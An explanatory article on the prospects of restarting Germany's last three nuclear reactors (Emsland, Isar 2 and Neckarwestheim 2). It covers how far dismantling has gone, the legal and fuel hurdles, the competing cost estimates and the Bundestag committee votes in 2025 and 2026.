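Each of the three plants has had permission to dismantle since 2024 at the latest. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht nach § 7 des Transparenzgesetzes* (2025), an annual report on decommissioning finances that the economy ministry sent to parliament in November 2025, describes the work done by the end of 2024:

| Reactor | Permit to dismantle | Work by the end of 2024 | Operator's expected completion |
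|---|---|---|---|
| Emsland | 26 September 2024, for the whole job | Planning and preparation for removing the reactor vessel's internal parts | Late 2030s |
| Isar 2 | 21 March 2024, first of two stages | Cooling circuit decontaminated, work on main coolant pump motors begun, main steam lines removed | Around 2040 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 5 April 2023 | Cooling circuit decontaminated, main coolant pipes cut from the reactor vessel and their removal begun | Late 2030s, for the nuclear part |

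Dismantling was furthest along at Neckarwestheim 2. Its owner received the dismantling permit ten days before the shutdown and started using it a month after. Anyone who wanted to restart the plant would have to replace, to nuclear standards, the main coolant pipes, which carry water under high pressure between the reactor vessel and the steam generators. The same applies to the steam lines at Isar 2. Emsland had, on paper, lost the least equipment.

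Dismantling work has continued since. In May 2026 the SPD said that dismantling was far advanced at all three plants, citing a 6 May statement by Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, parliamentary state secretary at the environment ministry. A year earlier the party had described the plants as mere concrete shells whose technology was being removed, which was an exaggeration for Emsland if the government's report is right. No public inventory lists every part that each plant would need to restart, and the AfD used this gap to argue for an expert commission.

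### What a restart would require

Parliament would first have to change the Atomic Energy Act to restore the reactors' right to produce power. The dispute over whether the remaining licence is enough for a restart would also return, and the restart would probably fail if the reactors had to meet the standard for new ones.

The dismantling permits are another legal obstacle to a restart. The Greens argue that they give the operators a secure right to continue dismantling. The AfD wants the state governments to revoke the permits, but an operator that objected could go to court and perhaps claim compensation.

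The plants would also need fuel. The Left Party (Die Linke) expects delivery to take at least a year, somewhat less than ministry officials estimated in 2022. Training new staff would take longer. The operators would have to carry out the periodic safety review that had been due in 2019. In 2022 the inspection company TÜV Süd saw no safety objection to running Isar 2 for longer, but it was assessing a working plant. Pipes and other components have since been removed, so that opinion cannot cover the plant in its current state.

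Finally, a restart needs an owner willing to run the reactors. Isar 2 would need two, because Munich's municipal utility, Stadtwerke München, co-owns the plant and holds the licence together with PreussenElektra. The AfD blames the law for the lack of investors, arguing that nobody will put money into an illegal business. It points to Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022 and later got approval from the US regulator to restart, but Palisades had an owner that wanted to bring it back. The German operators had already turned down longer operation in October 2022, when their plants were intact and the government was offering to change the law.

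### The estimates and who made them

The two cost estimates in the German debate reached the Bundestag mainly through the AfD, which quoted them in the environment committee in May 2026. KernD, the nuclear industry association, believes the most recently closed plants could restart within about three years. A study by Radiant Energy Group, a Chicago firm, covers a larger group of reactors, including some that closed in 2021 or earlier, such as Brokdorf and Krümmel.

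| Source | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| KernD, as quoted by the AfD | About three years and €1–3 billion per plant | Members include suppliers, who would get the work, and former operators |
| Radiant Energy Group, as quoted by the AfD | About €18 billion for some 12 GW | Greens and Left Party call it a lobby group |
| The operators, as reported by the SPD and Greens | Dismantling is irreversible, and they oppose abandoning it | They would carry the investment and the political risk, and have already planned and set aside money for dismantling |

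Radiant's figure is equivalent to €1.5 billion per GW, or about €2 billion for a reactor the size of Isar 2, which is within KernD's range. This agreement is weak evidence unless the two worked independently. The Greens call the Radiant study pseudoscientific and say it relies on newspaper articles and anonymous statements, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wieder in die Kernkraft einsteigen und strategische Fehler korrigieren* (2026). They regard a restart as effectively a new build and cite the French reactor Flamanville 3, whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion. This comparison assumes, without showing, that a restart resembles a new build. Whether it does depends on how many major components are gone, which differs between the plants.

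If the estimates were right, a restart could be profitable. Spread over ten years of normal output, a restart cost of €2 billion is about €20 per MWh before interest. Schult puts a reactor's running costs at €15 per MWh, excluding fixed costs such as staff and maintenance. The wholesale price in 2023 was €95 per MWh. The AfD claims that the last three reactors made a profit of €1.5 billion in their final three months. At the average market price, their output in that period was worth about €760 million, so they could have made that profit only by selling electricity in advance at the much higher prices of 2022.

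The operators know these numbers better than anyone and still don't want to restart. They may think the repair estimates are too low, or they may doubt that a German government would let them run the plants for ten years without interfering. After the reversals of 2010 and 2011, that doubt alone would be enough. The SPD has a point when it says that companies earning money from a restart see it differently from companies that would have to finance and run the plants. But the operators are not neutral either, since a restart would disrupt contracts and plans they have worked on for years.

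### From opposition to government

Before the February 2025 election, the CDU/CSU promised to examine whether the last reactors could restart. It then formed a government with the SPD, which rejects nuclear fission on principle. In May 2025 the new economy minister, Katherina Reiche of the CDU, said that the nuclear exit was complete.

The CDU/CSU's members of parliament took the same position. On 4 June 2025 the environment committee rejected an AfD motion for a moratorium on dismantling. The CDU/CSU called the motion backward-looking and suggested turning the old sites into centres of innovation. The AfD replied that the CDU/CSU's election programme had supported a return to nuclear power, and that the CDU/CSU might have dropped this position in the coalition talks.

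Pressure for a return to nuclear power grew again in spring 2026. The war on Iran unsettled energy markets, and the Greens spoke of one of the worst energy crises. The AfD complained that German industry paid 18 to 20 cents per kilowatt hour while American competitors paid only 8. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's shrinking share of nuclear power a strategic mistake. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at a press conference with the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, that he personally shared her view, but that it had no consequences for Germany because earlier governments had decided on the exit. "The decision is irreversible. I regret that," he said, as quoted in *Rückkehr zur Kernenergie* (2026), an article on KernD's website.

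Merz presented as fact something his coalition could in principle try to change, since parliament can amend the Atomic Energy Act at any time, as it did in 2022. He probably meant that the condition of the plants, the operators' refusal and the SPD's opposition together make a restart unrealistic.

On 6 May 2026 the economy committee rejected an AfD motion to return to nuclear power. The CDU/CSU said that dismantling was too far advanced for a quick restart and called the discussion window dressing. The SPD acknowledged that the war had changed the situation but argued that a restart would come too late to help. It preferred to expand renewables and improve the storage and distribution of surplus power. Surpluses had become common, with 573 hours of negative electricity prices in 2025 by the AfD's count.

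Two weeks later, on 20 May, the environment committee considered an AfD motion for an expert commission. Engineers and nuclear companies were to inspect nine closed reactors, estimate repair costs and rank the plants by how easily they could restart. Dismantling was to stop at once. All other groups voted against the motion. The SPD called the commission occupational therapy, saying the government's November report already described the state of each site. But that report is mainly about whether the operators can pay for decommissioning, and it contains no estimate of what a restart would cost.

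The CDU/CSU sounded less certain than it had on 6 May, saying that some analyses supported a return to nuclear power and others did not. It also faulted the AfD for neglecting safety, final waste storage and renewables. Votes like this are a poor measure of how many CDU/CSU politicians would like the reactors back, because the party refuses to cooperate with the AfD and voting for such a motion would also have meant breaking with the SPD. The argument continued outside parliament, with a letter from former plant managers in June 2026 and an appeal by experts in November.

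### Small new reactors

A restart and small modular reactors have little in common in practice, although politicians often discuss them together. A restart depends on old plants that lose more parts every month, whereas Germany could decide on small modular reactors years from now, even on the cleared sites of those plants. These reactors are new designs that manufacturers would build largely in factories. They would also require a different change in the law, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids new licences for commercial nuclear power stations.

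The government has been more open to this option. In March 2026 it told the economy committee that Germany should not shut itself off completely from new nuclear technologies, which other European countries consider central to their energy supply. The economy ministry had set up a unit to follow the development of these technologies. The government was not planning to build anything, and said that even with an entirely new decision, no new plant could be running by 2030. Until then it was relying on renewables and on new power stations under a separate strategy for securing supply.
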